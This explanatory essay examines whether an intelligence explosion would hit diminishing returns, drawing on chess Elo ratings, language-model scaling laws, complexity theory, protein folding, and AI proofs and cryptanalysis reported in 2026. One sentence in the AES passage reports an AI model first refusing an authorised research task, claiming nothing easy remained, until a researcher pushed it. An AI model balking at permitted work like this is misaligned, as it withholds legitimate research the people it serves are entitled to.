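An observer partway through this process would have trouble telling how it would end. Suppose an AI system's ability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 in the next and 30 in the month after. If the pattern continued, its ability would grow faster than exponentially but would not become infinite in a finite time. Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period can determine how the process will end without assumptions about what comes later. He suggests that regulators might require AI companies to report their generation times, which are easier to observe than intelligence.

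Progress could still be fast and dangerous even if its rate never became infinite. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate.

### Where growth could level off

Ord also lists a limit on resources. The solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars. If more intelligence requires more matter and energy than the solar system can supply, further growth has to wait for slow expansion into space.

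The slowdown in transistor density is evidence only about the limits of silicon, and it is incomplete evidence because designers have kept raising performance per dollar by other means. Even a hard limit on silicon would not rule out gains from better algorithms or another kind of hardware. Ord adds that people often picture an intelligence explosion ending in a perfectly rational being, which is what would happen if only the limits of reasoning applied. An explosion that reached a different limit could stop well short of that, and explosions that started from different systems could stop at different levels.

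## Chess engines: exponential inputs and steady rating gains

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought the record of computer chess counted against an intelligence explosion. In January 2018 he wrote a series of posts for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, with a graph of computer chess ratings since the 1980s. Ratings had risen in a nearly straight line, even though computing power had grown exponentially under Moore's law and the performance of chess algorithms had grown exponentially too.

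Felten then supposed that designing machines is like playing chess. Each machine would still design a better one, but the pace of improvement would depend only on the logarithm of the designer's intelligence. If I is intelligence and T is time:

dI/dt = log I, so T = ∫ dI/log I ≈ I/log I, and therefore I ≈ T log T

The pace of improvement, log I, changes so slowly that intelligence at time T is roughly T times the latest pace. I exceeds T only by that modest factor, so log I is close to log T. A machine with an intelligence of 1,000,000 units would improve only twice as fast as one with 1,000. Felten called this growth "barely more than linear". In the standard research equation, it corresponds to a growth exponent, p, just above zero.

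Felten found the logarithmic assumption very plausible and argued that the burden of proof lay with those who, like Good, expect an explosion. But he supported it with an analogy between chess and machine design, not a measurement of machine design, and it implies much steeper diminishing returns than economists usually assume. If the exponent λ on research input is 0.5, a workforce a hundred times as large makes progress ten times as fast. Under Felten's logarithm, a hundredfold increase in input from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the pace.

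In 2013, Yudkowsky described an even more pessimistic version, which he called "intelligence fizzle" and rejected. In this version, an AI that puts work w into improving itself gains log w, and reinvesting that gain raises it to log(w + log w). If w is 1,000, the first round yields 6.908 and the second 6.915, so improvement nearly stops after the first round. On this view, millions of minds as able as the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one would.

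### What a rating measures

The physicist Arpad Elo designed the rating system that chess officials use. It converts the difference between two players' ratings into an expected score, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. For a player rated d points above the opponent:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A rating lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64 per cent. A lead of 400 points gives 91 per cent, or odds of ten to one, and every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. A rating is therefore a logarithmic measure of playing strength.

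Felten put the historical growth of engine ratings at about 50 points a year. That multiplies an engine's odds against a fixed opponent by 10^(50/400), or about 1.33, each year. The table shows how an engine improving at that rate would do against its original version.

| Years | Rating gained | Odds against the original | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1.33 to 1 | 57% |
| 2 | 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
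| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The rating grows in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially, and the expected score flattens out. All three columns describe the same games.

Several of Felten's readers made this objection. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), he agreed that an exponentiated rating, which he called ExpElo, makes the same predictions as Elo. He still thought Elo was the more natural measure, because chess officials had adopted it long before anyone was arguing about AI, and the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 points wide. One reader replied that the only underlying fact is how players rank, so any numerical scale is arbitrary. Felten agreed that this was arguably true for chess, but said other tasks have an obvious measure, such as the error rate in image recognition.

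Even an obvious measure can mislead about usefulness. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten imagined a system whose error rate falls smoothly over many years. Nobody benefits from using it while it makes more mistakes than people do. Its value rises sharply soon after it overtakes them, then levels off because few mistakes remain. He offered this as a reason not to expect an explosion, but a reader asked whether such a sudden step, repeated across many kinds of work, would itself be an explosion.

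### Conclusions that survive a change of scale

Ord uses chess to show that the choice of scale can make the same progress look like increasing or diminishing returns.

Felten's own equation shows how much can change. Suppose that J is a second measure of the same machines, related to I as ExpElo is to Elo, so that J = e^I. The equation becomes:

dJ/dt = J log(log J)

J grows roughly as T^T, which is faster than any exponential, even though the same machines and dates showed barely more than linear growth before.

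Ord does show that if growth reaches infinity in a finite time on one scale, it does so on every scale that rises without limit whenever the first one does. Felten's process never reaches infinity in a finite time, whether we measure it by I or by J. His assumption therefore rules out the most extreme mathematical form of an intelligence explosion, which Ord also considers unlikely. But we can't infer from it whether the machines would soon be far more capable than people. Ord's rule doesn't apply to a scale with a maximum, such as the expected score, where unlimited growth in strength only brings a player closer to 100 per cent.

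Some facts do not depend on a rating scale, including which engine beats which, when a machine first beat the world champion, and how much computing it needed. The amount of computing is especially relevant to AI research. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) measures progress in Stockfish, the leading chess engine, by how much faster a computer would have to be to give the same improvement. By a rule from Stockfish's developers, a gain of ΔE points is equivalent to using a computer e^(ΔE/143) times as fast. If better software alone added 50 points a year, each unit of computing would become about 42 per cent more effective every year.

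This efficiency is A in the standard research equation, and it determines how many AI researchers a given number of computers can run. Elo ratings can therefore rise in a straight line while the AI workforce grows exponentially. Felten's graph is better evidence against the idea that each researcher would quickly become much cleverer.

### The price of a rating point

Chess engines get diminishing returns from more computing power because they look ahead. If each side always had ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead would mean examining 10,000 positions, and looking six moves ahead would mean examining a million. Programmers have found ways to skip most of these positions, but each further move still multiplies the work.

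Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected results for chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Ratings rose by an average of 37.6 points a year, and a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points, or about 73 per doubling. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997, had expected a tenfold increase to add 200 points, or 60 per doubling. Stockfish's rule implies about 99 points per doubling.

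Thompson and colleagues found that computing power accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in ratings. This probably overstates hardware's contribution, because software was improving during the same years. They mention a study that found a modern program could have matched Kasparov on an ordinary 1994 computer with a 100-megahertz processor. Deep Blue needed special hardware that examined 200 million positions a second. The size of the historical gain is also uncertain. rebel13.nl (2021) compared two lists of engine ratings and found that the best engines had gained 585 points since 2006 on one and 778 on the other, mainly because the lists calculate ratings differently.

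Whether extra computing helps at all can also depend on the software. *Why our universe has already had its one and only foom*, a LessWrong post ("foom" is slang for fast takeoff), argues that every doubling of resources tends to add about the same amount of capability. It concedes that this was not true of Go for many years. Some of the strongest Go programs of the 1990s relied on handwritten rules and did not play better on faster computers. With new search methods, Go programs then began to improve with added computing much as chess programs had.

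Programs that teach themselves show a similar pattern. AlphaZero, like its predecessor AlphaGo Zero, learns by self-play, so better play produces better training games. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Andy Jones found that such programs gain a constant number of Elo points in the game of Hex each time their training compute is multiplied by ten. The gain was the same on boards of different sizes. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) note that a constant Elo gain per tenfold increase in compute is equivalent to playing strength growing as a power of compute.

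Self-play is a feedback loop, and it did not cause runaway improvement in these games. But the loop only adjusts the program's neural network. It does not improve the learning method, improve the chips, or add researchers. An AI that worked on AI research could do all three.

Chess programmers could afford exponentially more computing because Moore's law kept making it cheaper. Thompson and colleagues warn that if computing stops getting cheaper, each further 242 points will cost ten times as much as the last. They also found that ten times the computing added only 246 points in Go and 6.7 points, on a scale from 0 to 100, in the accuracy of predicted protein structures. Better methods can reduce the computing needed, but a developer who relied on computing power alone would soon run out of money.

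### Through the human range

Despite diminishing returns, chess engines overtook every human player. A program first played a full game of chess in 1957. In 1967, MacHack IV became the first program to enter a tournament, where it drew one game and lost four. An engine beat Kasparov in 1997, and engines continued to improve after that.

CCRL (2026), a group that tests engines against one another, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 for fast games in May 2026. Another list, by Schüle (2026) in *CEGT*, rated Stockfish 18 at 3612. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest human rating ever, 2882, in 2014. The gap of 730 to 910 points implies that Stockfish would score 98.5 to 99.5 per cent against Carlsen at his peak. These figures are approximate because the engines on such lists play each other, not people, so the human and engine scales may have diverged.

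Yudkowsky has long argued that the whole range of human intelligence is a small part of the possible scale. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) takes this view seriously but finds it hard to explain why the distance from a mouse to an average person should be so much greater than the distance from that person to Einstein. In chess, the human champion was nowhere near the top of the scale, which supports Yudkowsky's view. But engines took about forty years to get from their first full game to beating him, so the range of human skill in chess is not narrow.

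Gwern suggests that people misjudge how engines pass through the human range because they cannot tell bad players apart. Engines below that range all look equally incompetent, and progress suddenly looks impressive once they enter it. Gwern also argues that small advantages add up over a series of decisions. The engine Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016, had an expected score of about 94 per cent in one game against Carlsen at his peak. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches.

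Human evolution is another argument against treating logarithmic returns as a law. Yudkowsky, who admits he is oversimplifying, notes that the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. The LessWrong post accepts that humans are an exception, since a brain only about three times as large brought mastery of the world. It argues that this was possible because apes already had excellent perception and movement and lacked only symbolic reasoning. The author doubted that AI could make a similar leap because researchers had not neglected any comparable ability, a claim that chess ratings can't test.

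### Draws and perfect play

Chess has a ceiling, because no player can do better than choose the best move every time. Felten used this fact in his 2018 reply to estimate how much room for improvement was left. Suppose a player makes one mistake every two games, so that half the games contain none. Even against a perfect opponent, the player would average at least half a point in those games and so score at least 25 per cent overall. By the Elo formula, the perfect opponent can then be at most about 190 points stronger.

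He cited research by the computer scientist Ken Regan that put perfect play at a rating of about 3600, and predicted that engine ratings would stop rising within a few years. The 2026 rating is close to Regan's estimate on one list (3612) but well above it on the other (3792). The lists don't share a zero point, so we can't tell from either rating whether he was right.

Draws are more informative. Schröder's *Diary STC rating list* gives results from January 2026 for a development version of Stockfish, which won 33 per cent, drew 62 per cent and lost 5 per cent of 27,000 games against other strong engines. *STC Rating List November 20, 2025* (2025) reports draws in 64.5 per cent of 243,600 games. White won almost five times as many of those games as Black, which suggests that the testers chose openings that favoured White. Balanced openings would probably have produced more draws.

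The share of drawn games appears to have risen over the past decade. *CCRL draw percentage?*, a forum discussion, lists three leading engines from 2015 and early 2016 that had drawn 48 to 60 per cent of their games. *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* lists six strong engines that had drawn 61 to 67 per cent by early 2026. The comparison is rough because the engines faced different opponents under different conditions. The person who posted the earlier figures also saw no trend in them.

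If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, extra computing will eventually add nothing to an engine's rating. Two engines that always draw have the same rating even if one has a thousand times as much computing power. This limit comes from the rules of chess, so testers can partly avoid it by changing the game. In Chess324, which shuffles the starting places of some pieces, Stockfish 18 scored 63.5 per cent over 6,300 games, according to Banks's *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (18th July)*. Research as a whole has no equivalent limit set by rules, although some individual problems have a best answer that no amount of intelligence can improve.

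Near-perfect play also makes high ability available on inexpensive hardware. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) observe in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that any budget smartphone can now beat the world champion. A supercomputer may still be stronger than the phone, but a person would hardly notice the difference because they would lose to both.

### Scaling laws for language models

Language models also need exponentially more computing for steady improvement. During training, a model predicts the next piece of text, and its error, called the loss, is larger when it gave a low probability to the text that came next. Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 that the loss falls as a power of the computing used in training. Some loss will always remain, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that each halving of the rest takes about 90 times as much computing.

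Users do not care about the loss itself, however. They want the model to finish a job. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, show that small gains in accuracy can greatly extend the jobs a model can finish. Suppose that it gets each step right with probability p and cannot correct mistakes. Its chance of completing t steps is p^t, so the longest task it can complete half the time has this many steps:

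H = ln 0.5/ln p

| Accuracy on each step | Steps it can complete half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

With each improvement, the length of task that could be completed would grow about tenfold, but a test of single steps would show gains of 9 points, then 0.9, then 0.09, so progress would seem to be ending.

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that required almost no knowledge or planning. They gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number, then named words from the list turn by turn and asked for a running total of their numbers. Nearly all the models got the first step right. When models with 4 to 32 billion parameters answered without reasoning first, even the best fell below 50 per cent accuracy within 15 turns, but larger models lasted longer than smaller ones.

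The formula is too simple in one respect, because the models made more mistakes as they went on. When the researchers planted errors in a model's earlier answers, its later answers got worse too. Letting the model reason before answering solved this, but making it larger did not. Without such reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps in a single reply, while its reasoning version, R1, completed more than 100. GPT-5, the best model they tested in 2025, completed more than 2,100.

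These results show that gains on short tests can shrink without gains in useful work shrinking too, but compute may still have diminishing returns. Halving the error rate on each step roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete. If step errors fall at the same rate as the loss, each doubling of task length takes 90 times as much training compute.

Actual progress has been much faster than that. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of software tasks by how long they take people. It found that the length of task models could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every seven months. By Epoch AI's estimate, the computing used to train leading models was growing only about four- to fivefold a year, far less than 90-fold every seven months. Better algorithms, data and training methods must account for much of the progress, unless errors on real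 tasks fall much faster than the loss.

The choice of measure affects forecasts of AI progress, as it does in chess. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use the same AI. One checks its work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct, so improvement stops at 100 per cent accuracy. The other wants to hand over longer and longer projects, so improvement has no such limit. When the researchers plotted METR's trend as success rates on tasks of four minutes, one hour and four hours, cheaper models eventually caught up with the most expensive ones. When they plotted it as task length, the gap kept widening.

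Ord also warns against reading too much into task length. METR's longest tasks take humans only 16 hours. Even an infinite task length would show only that a system was perfectly reliable at tasks of that kind. It might still be poor at learning from a few examples or having original ideas, both of which AI research may require.

Scaling laws also describe what happens when developers add computing without changing their methods. Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that much algorithmic progress has made the loss fall more steeply as computing grows. If a new method doubled the exponent in the scaling law, halving the error would take about 9.5 times as much computing instead of 90 times as much.

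## Hard computational problems: what complexity theory does and does not limit

Chess engines need more computation for each further move they look ahead, because every extra move multiplies the number of possible positions. The computation needed for many useful problems, from planning deliveries to simulating molecules, grows in a similar way. Computational complexity is how fast the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Some critics infer from it that even a very intelligent machine would do only slightly better than people at these problems, because the same mathematics limits every mind.

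### Polynomial and exponential growth

Suppose a computer carries out a billion steps a second. Comparing every item on a list of n items with every other takes about n² steps. Trying every possible selection from the list takes 2ⁿ steps, because each item can be in or out.

| Items (n) | Time for n² steps | Time for n³ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 microseconds | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
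| 30 | 0.9 microseconds | 27 microseconds | 1 second |
| 50 | 2.5 microseconds | 125 microseconds | 13 days |
| 60 | 3.6 microseconds | 216 microseconds | 37 years |
| 100 | 10 microseconds | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

Computer scientists call growth rates such as n² and n³ polynomial and 2ⁿ exponential. Faster computers hardly help with exponential growth. In the same time, a computer a million times as fast could handle a thousand times as many items if the work grows as n², but only 20 more items if it grows as 2ⁿ.

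The travelling-salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. Ten cities allow 181,440 different routes, and twenty allow about 61 quadrillion. There are much better methods than trying them all, but nobody knows one that always finds the shortest route in polynomial time.

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. A completed sudoku grid, for example, is easy to check even if it was hard to fill in. The travelling-salesman problem is NP-hard, which means a polynomial-time method for solving it would provide one for every problem in NP. No one knows whether such a method exists, and this open question is called P versus NP.

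Most experts think that no algorithm solves NP-hard problems in polynomial time. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put his confidence that P and NP differ at 96 per cent. He had lowered it from 97 to 95 after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain NP-hard problems take exponential time. Some growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential, so an NP-hard problem need not take as long as the last column of the table shows.

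Aaronson raised his figure again when both companies proved that a related calculation is hard. The determinant of a two-by-two table of numbers is ad − bc, and changing the minus sign to a plus gives the permanent, ad + bc. For a 13-by-13 table, each is a sum of more than six billion products, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. The determinant has efficient shortcuts, but the new proofs establish that no sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a polynomial number of steps. The permanents of large enough tables are therefore out of reach for any intelligence that computes them this way.

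### Naam's N² argument

Ramez Naam based his main objection to fast takeoff on computational chemistry. In passages that Gwern quotes, he noted that a dollar buys trillions of times as much computing power as it did when the field began in the 1950s, yet modelling molecules is still hard. Even the fastest and least accurate methods need computation that grows as N², where N is the size of the system, and the computation needed to simulate quantum systems exactly grows exponentially.

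Naam then supposed that designing intelligence is an N² problem too. In this model, a team of capability 1 does one unit of design work, a mind of capability 2 does two, and designing a mind of capability N takes N² units. The mind of capability 2 can therefore design only a mind of capability √2, or about 1.41, which is about 70 per cent of its own capability. Naam concluded that this was "not escape velocity".

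Designing a mind of capability 2 should have taken four units of work, so the example is consistent only if the team had four times as long as its creation would get. In a second post, Naam removes the problem by assuming that a mind of capability 1 can create one of capability 2, which means each unit of capability must supply four units of work per generation. A mind of capability 2 then supplies eight units and can design a mind of capability √8, or 2.83. Successive minds have capabilities of 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, approaching 4 without reaching it. Naam reported that capability levelled off in this way for almost any difficulty curve steeper than a straight line.

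Yet even this series ends with a machine that has four times the research ability of the whole team that built the first one. Gwern objects that "escape velocity", meaning endless growth, is unnecessary because the danger or benefit depends on where the improvement stops.

The series also levels off only because each mind in the model starts from nothing. A real AI could copy itself with almost no work, as Gwern points out, so its successor would never be worse than itself. If it starts from its existing design, it has to do only the extra work. On Naam's curve, going from capability 1 to 2 then takes 4 − 1 = 3 units. If each unit of capability supplies three units of work per generation, the series becomes 1, 2, 3.2, 4.4, 5.7, 7.1 and so on. The gain settles at about 1.5 per generation, and capability has no ceiling. This is the same linear growth that the standard research equation gives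 when the returns parameter, r, is 0.5.

Naam also assumed a fixed supply of computing, and acknowledged that his curves left out hardware added over time. Doubling a mind's capability takes four times as much work. A mind that is twice as capable does twice as much work, so doubling the number of computers would supply the rest. Capability would then double every generation for as long as the number of computers did. Spending on AI chips rose fifteenfold between early 2023 and late 2025, which is nearly four doublings. No buyer could sustain that growth for long, but a few doublings could matter a great deal if they began near human level.

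The N² curve has little support. In chemistry, N is something a chemist can count, such as the electrons in a molecule, but intelligence has no comparable count, and Naam offered the figure only "by analogy". The available measurements fall on both sides of his assumption. The history of chips implies an r of about 5, and estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all more favorable than he supposed. For the American economy as a whole, r is only about 0.3, which is less favorable.

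### Gwern's eight steps

Naam's model concerns the difficulty of designing minds. A broader version of the argument concerns the difficulty of everything a mind might do once it exists. Gwern reconstructs it in eight steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces, such as planning routes, proving theorems and playing Go, are NP-hard or in similarly difficult classes.
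2. An agent can solve such a task only when it is small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger tasks than its rivals.
4. Solving a slightly larger task brings only a slightly larger reward.
5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. An AI that became the best agent would therefore make little difference in the long run.
7. If each AI makes little difference, all of them together make little difference.
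8. The arrival of intelligent machines will therefore make little difference in the long run.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows but considers each of the first five steps doubtful or false. Go is an immediate problem for the argument. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, wrote that people who work on computationally hard problems need never fear running out of work, and in the same passage mentioned that programs had become superhuman at chess and Go. When generalized to boards of any size, those games are at least as hard as anything in NP, but a program did not have to solve them to beat every human player.

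Complexity results usually describe the worst case, the hardest problem of a given size. Practical problems tend to have regularities that make them easier. Gwern quotes a 2012 paper by the computer scientist Jussi Rintanen on automated planning, which is NP-hard even when the length of the plan is limited. Rintanen's program turned one airport-traffic problem into a logical formula with 1.12 million variables and proved that no plan of a certain length existed, which would have been infeasible by trying every combination of values.

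Many users will also accept a slightly imperfect answer. According to Gwern, researchers have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 points, even though the number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits. For a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world, they had by 2007 found a route at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest one. A superintelligent route planner could shorten that route only slightly, so a traveller would have little need for the perfect answer.

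Approximation also has limits. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*, the conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to get even a slightly better approximation than a standard method guarantees. One such problem is to split a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. The standard method always achieves at least 87.8 per cent of the maximum, and guaranteeing more on every network is NP-hard. A program can still do much better on the networks that people care about, but we shouldn't expect good approximations to every hard problem.

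### Speed, resources and small advantages

The third step of the argument treats agents as roughly equal if they face the same difficulty curve. But complexity theory leaves out constant factors, such as hardware speed and how well the program is written, so one agent can be a million times as fast as another on the same curve. Gwern quotes Aaronson's remark that a proof of P ≠ NP would limit human brains as much as computers. To overpower people, machines would only need better rules of thumb than evolution gave us, not fast solutions to every NP problem.

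The value of a constant-factor speed-up depends on how fast running time grows with problem size. Gwern argues that optimised software and specialised chips could let an AI handle problems twice or ten times as large, which is a substantial difference. If running time grows as n², solving a problem ten times as large in the same time requires a hundredfold speed-up, which is realistic. If it grows as 2ⁿ, the same speed-up adds only six or seven items to the largest problem the AI can solve in that time. The same limits apply to buying more computers. Gwern's argument is therefore strong for polynomial problems but weak for solving exponential ones exactly, where an AI would have to gain its advantage from approximation or a better method.

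Gwern's reply to the fourth and fifth steps is that a small advantage can bring a large reward when agents compete, whatever the shape of the curve. If a shipping company keeps 3 per cent of its revenue as profit and better planning saves it another 1 per cent of revenue, its profit rises by a third, and it can use the money to undercut its rivals. An investor who earns 1 per cent a year more than everyone else has about 64 per cent more after fifty years.

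Brains may be another example of diminishing returns that still had large consequences. According to Gwern, a mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a human 86 billion. Cats do not seem ten times as clever as mice, so the returns to additional neurons may have been diminishing all along. Yet humans, with about 113 times as many neurons as cats, went to the Moon. Neuron counts are a crude measure of computing, and humans also had hands and language, but critics who think small cognitive gains have small consequences have to explain this case.

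AI also would not need to solve larger problems than people do. Gwern imagines an exact software copy of a human brain, which would face the same limits as the original. If billions of copies could run on cheap computers, they would transform society through their numbers alone. This refutes the seventh step, though it assumes somebody can build human-level AI and run it cheaply.

### Protein folding in theory and practice

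Naam listed some cases of protein folding among the exponentially difficult problems, and the later history of the field is a good test of his argument. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. If each of 100 amino acids could take three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that trying them all would take a protein longer than the lifetime of the universe, but real proteins often fold in less than a second.

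In the 1990s computer scientists proved that finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is NP-hard, even in a simplified model where the chain has to follow the lines of a grid. But the theorem covers every possible chain, and living things use a tiny and unusual selection of them. A chain that folded slowly or unreliably would be of little use to a cell, so natural selection has removed most such chains.

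AlphaFold 2, a program that DeepMind presented in 2020, took advantage of this. Its developers trained it on the roughly 170,000 structures that experimenters had already worked out, instead of having it search through all the possible shapes or simulate the physics of folding. It also compared each new protein with related ones from other species. If two distant positions on the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein.

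Every two years, research teams taking part in an assessment called CASP predict protein structures that experimenters have determined but not yet published. AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4 out of 100, which is close to the accuracy of experiments for many proteins. On the hardest targets, the best median score rose from about 59 in 2018 to 87 in 2020. The study of computing power described in the chess section found that a tenfold increase in computing added 6.7 points to protein prediction scores. At that rate, the 28-point gain would have taken about 15,000 times as much computing, most of which a better method made unnecessary.

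The general problem remains NP-hard, and AlphaFold 2 left several practical problems unsolved. It predicts a protein's final structure, not how the chain folds. It is less reliable for proteins with few known relatives and for those that switch between shapes, and many proteins contain long stretches with no fixed shape. These gaps have more to do with missing experimental data than with computational complexity. Naam was right that the exact calculation is intractable, but biologists mostly needed a different, easier calculation.

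### Allen's complexity brake

*The Singularity Isn't Near*, by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves, makes another argument with "complexity" in its name, but that argument is unrelated to complexity theory. MIT Technology Review published the article in October 2011. It was a response to Ray Kurzweil's forecast that machines would far surpass human intelligence by 2045.

Allen and Greaves argued that as scientists look more deeply into a natural system, they usually need more specialised knowledge to describe it and have to extend their theories in increasingly complicated ways. They called this the complexity brake. In a passage Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they described the brain as an extreme case because evolution has shaped every structure in it for a particular purpose, whereas a computer chip has billions of identical transistors. They also thought that breakthroughs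 in neuroscience arrive irregularly, so exponential progress in hardware would not bring exponential progress in understanding the brain.

The complexity brake is a claim about research productivity, and no theorem supports or refutes it. It resembles Chollet's view that science gets harder as knowledge accumulates, and other fields provide good evidence for that. But Allen and Greaves needed a further premise to extend their argument from neuroscience to AI. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists three ways to obtain the software for human-level AI: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. The complexity brake applies mainly to the first.

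Kurzweil replied within days in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen had cited only an essay from 2001 and ignored the arguments in Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. He had already summarised one of those arguments for another critic in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*. He argued that the genome contains the design of the brain and, because it is highly repetitive, compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes. Kurzweil concluded that the design is about a billion times simpler than the finished brain, in which the same patterns recur many times.

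The genome limits how much information the inherited design can contain, but its size is a poor guide to how hard that design is to understand, because a short set of instructions can have consequences that take enormous effort to work out. To derive a brain from the genome, a scientist would have to work out how the proteins it specifies fold and how billions of cells then develop together. An adult brain also contains information from decades of learning, which is not in the genome.

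A better answer is that engineers may be able to build a mind without understanding one. Cannon (2011) made this reply in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, though he had in mind scanning and simulating a brain. Developers of language models instead trained artificial networks on text and other data, without brain scans or a theory of the brain, and the resulting abilities surprised many of them. Allen and Greaves had written that nobody could create the software for a singularity without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. Language models don't refute that claim, because they haven't brought about a singularity, but they show how far developers can get without such an understanding. How much effort it will take to keep improving these systems is a separate question, and estimates should rest on measurements of AI research rather than on the brain's complexity.

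### Old problems that gave way in 2026

Several results from 2026 suggest that decades of failure by experts are weak evidence that a problem lies near the limit of what any intelligence could do. The most famous is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it.

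The proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Mathematicians had looked for a proof for 167 years, and Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that two independent groups confirmed this one the next day. P versus NP is about this gap between finding and checking. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most a given length is one of the hardest problems in NP, but that result concerns methods that work for every statement, and it doesn't show how hard any particular theorem is to prove.

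Few people had expected the proof so soon. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a date for an AI-assisted proof. A group of skilled forecasters had given only a 10 per cent chance that, by the end of the year, anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, a list of famous questions that includes this one. People may also have been close to a solution without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without it, which mathematicians were still examining.

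A sceptic could reply that AI solves whichever problems happen to suit it, and that its failures go unreported. Yudkowsky, quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, answered that people had for decades named the Riemann Hypothesis as a sign of dangerously capable AI. That makes luck in the choice of problem a poor explanation. But mathematics lets a computer check its own work, as few other fields do, so success there may not carry over to tasks whose results are slow or hard to judge.

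HAWK, a cryptographic method for signing digital messages, was designed to withstand quantum computers and was a candidate for an American standard. It had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK that the model Claude Mythos Preview had found in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

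HAWK depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would allow an attack, but they did not know whether an attacker could find one in HAWK's lattice. Mythos found one. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew their scheme on 29 July. The attack combined known mathematical tools, so a lack of time or attention had kept the experts from finding it.

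The attack still takes exponential time. It effectively halves the length of the key, so doubling the length would restore the original protection. For HAWK, that made the signatures too cumbersome to be attractive. In general, though, longer keys favour the defender, because they slightly increase the computation needed to sign a message but multiply the computation needed for an attack. Where the best attack really does take exponential time, a more intelligent attacker gains little from extra computing power and has to find another flaw.

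Anthropic spent a similar sum on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which cryptographers have studied intensively since its adoption in 2001. The model at first refused to try, on the grounds that nothing easy was left to find. After a researcher prodded it, it sped up the best attack on a weakened version of AES by a factor of 200 to 800. But that attack requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which is impossible in practice, and it doesn't work on the full cipher. The contrast with HAWK fits the usual pattern of diminishing returns, in which a heavily studied problem yields less than a neglected one, but two cases are too few to measure how quickly returns diminish.

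### Proven limits on algorithms

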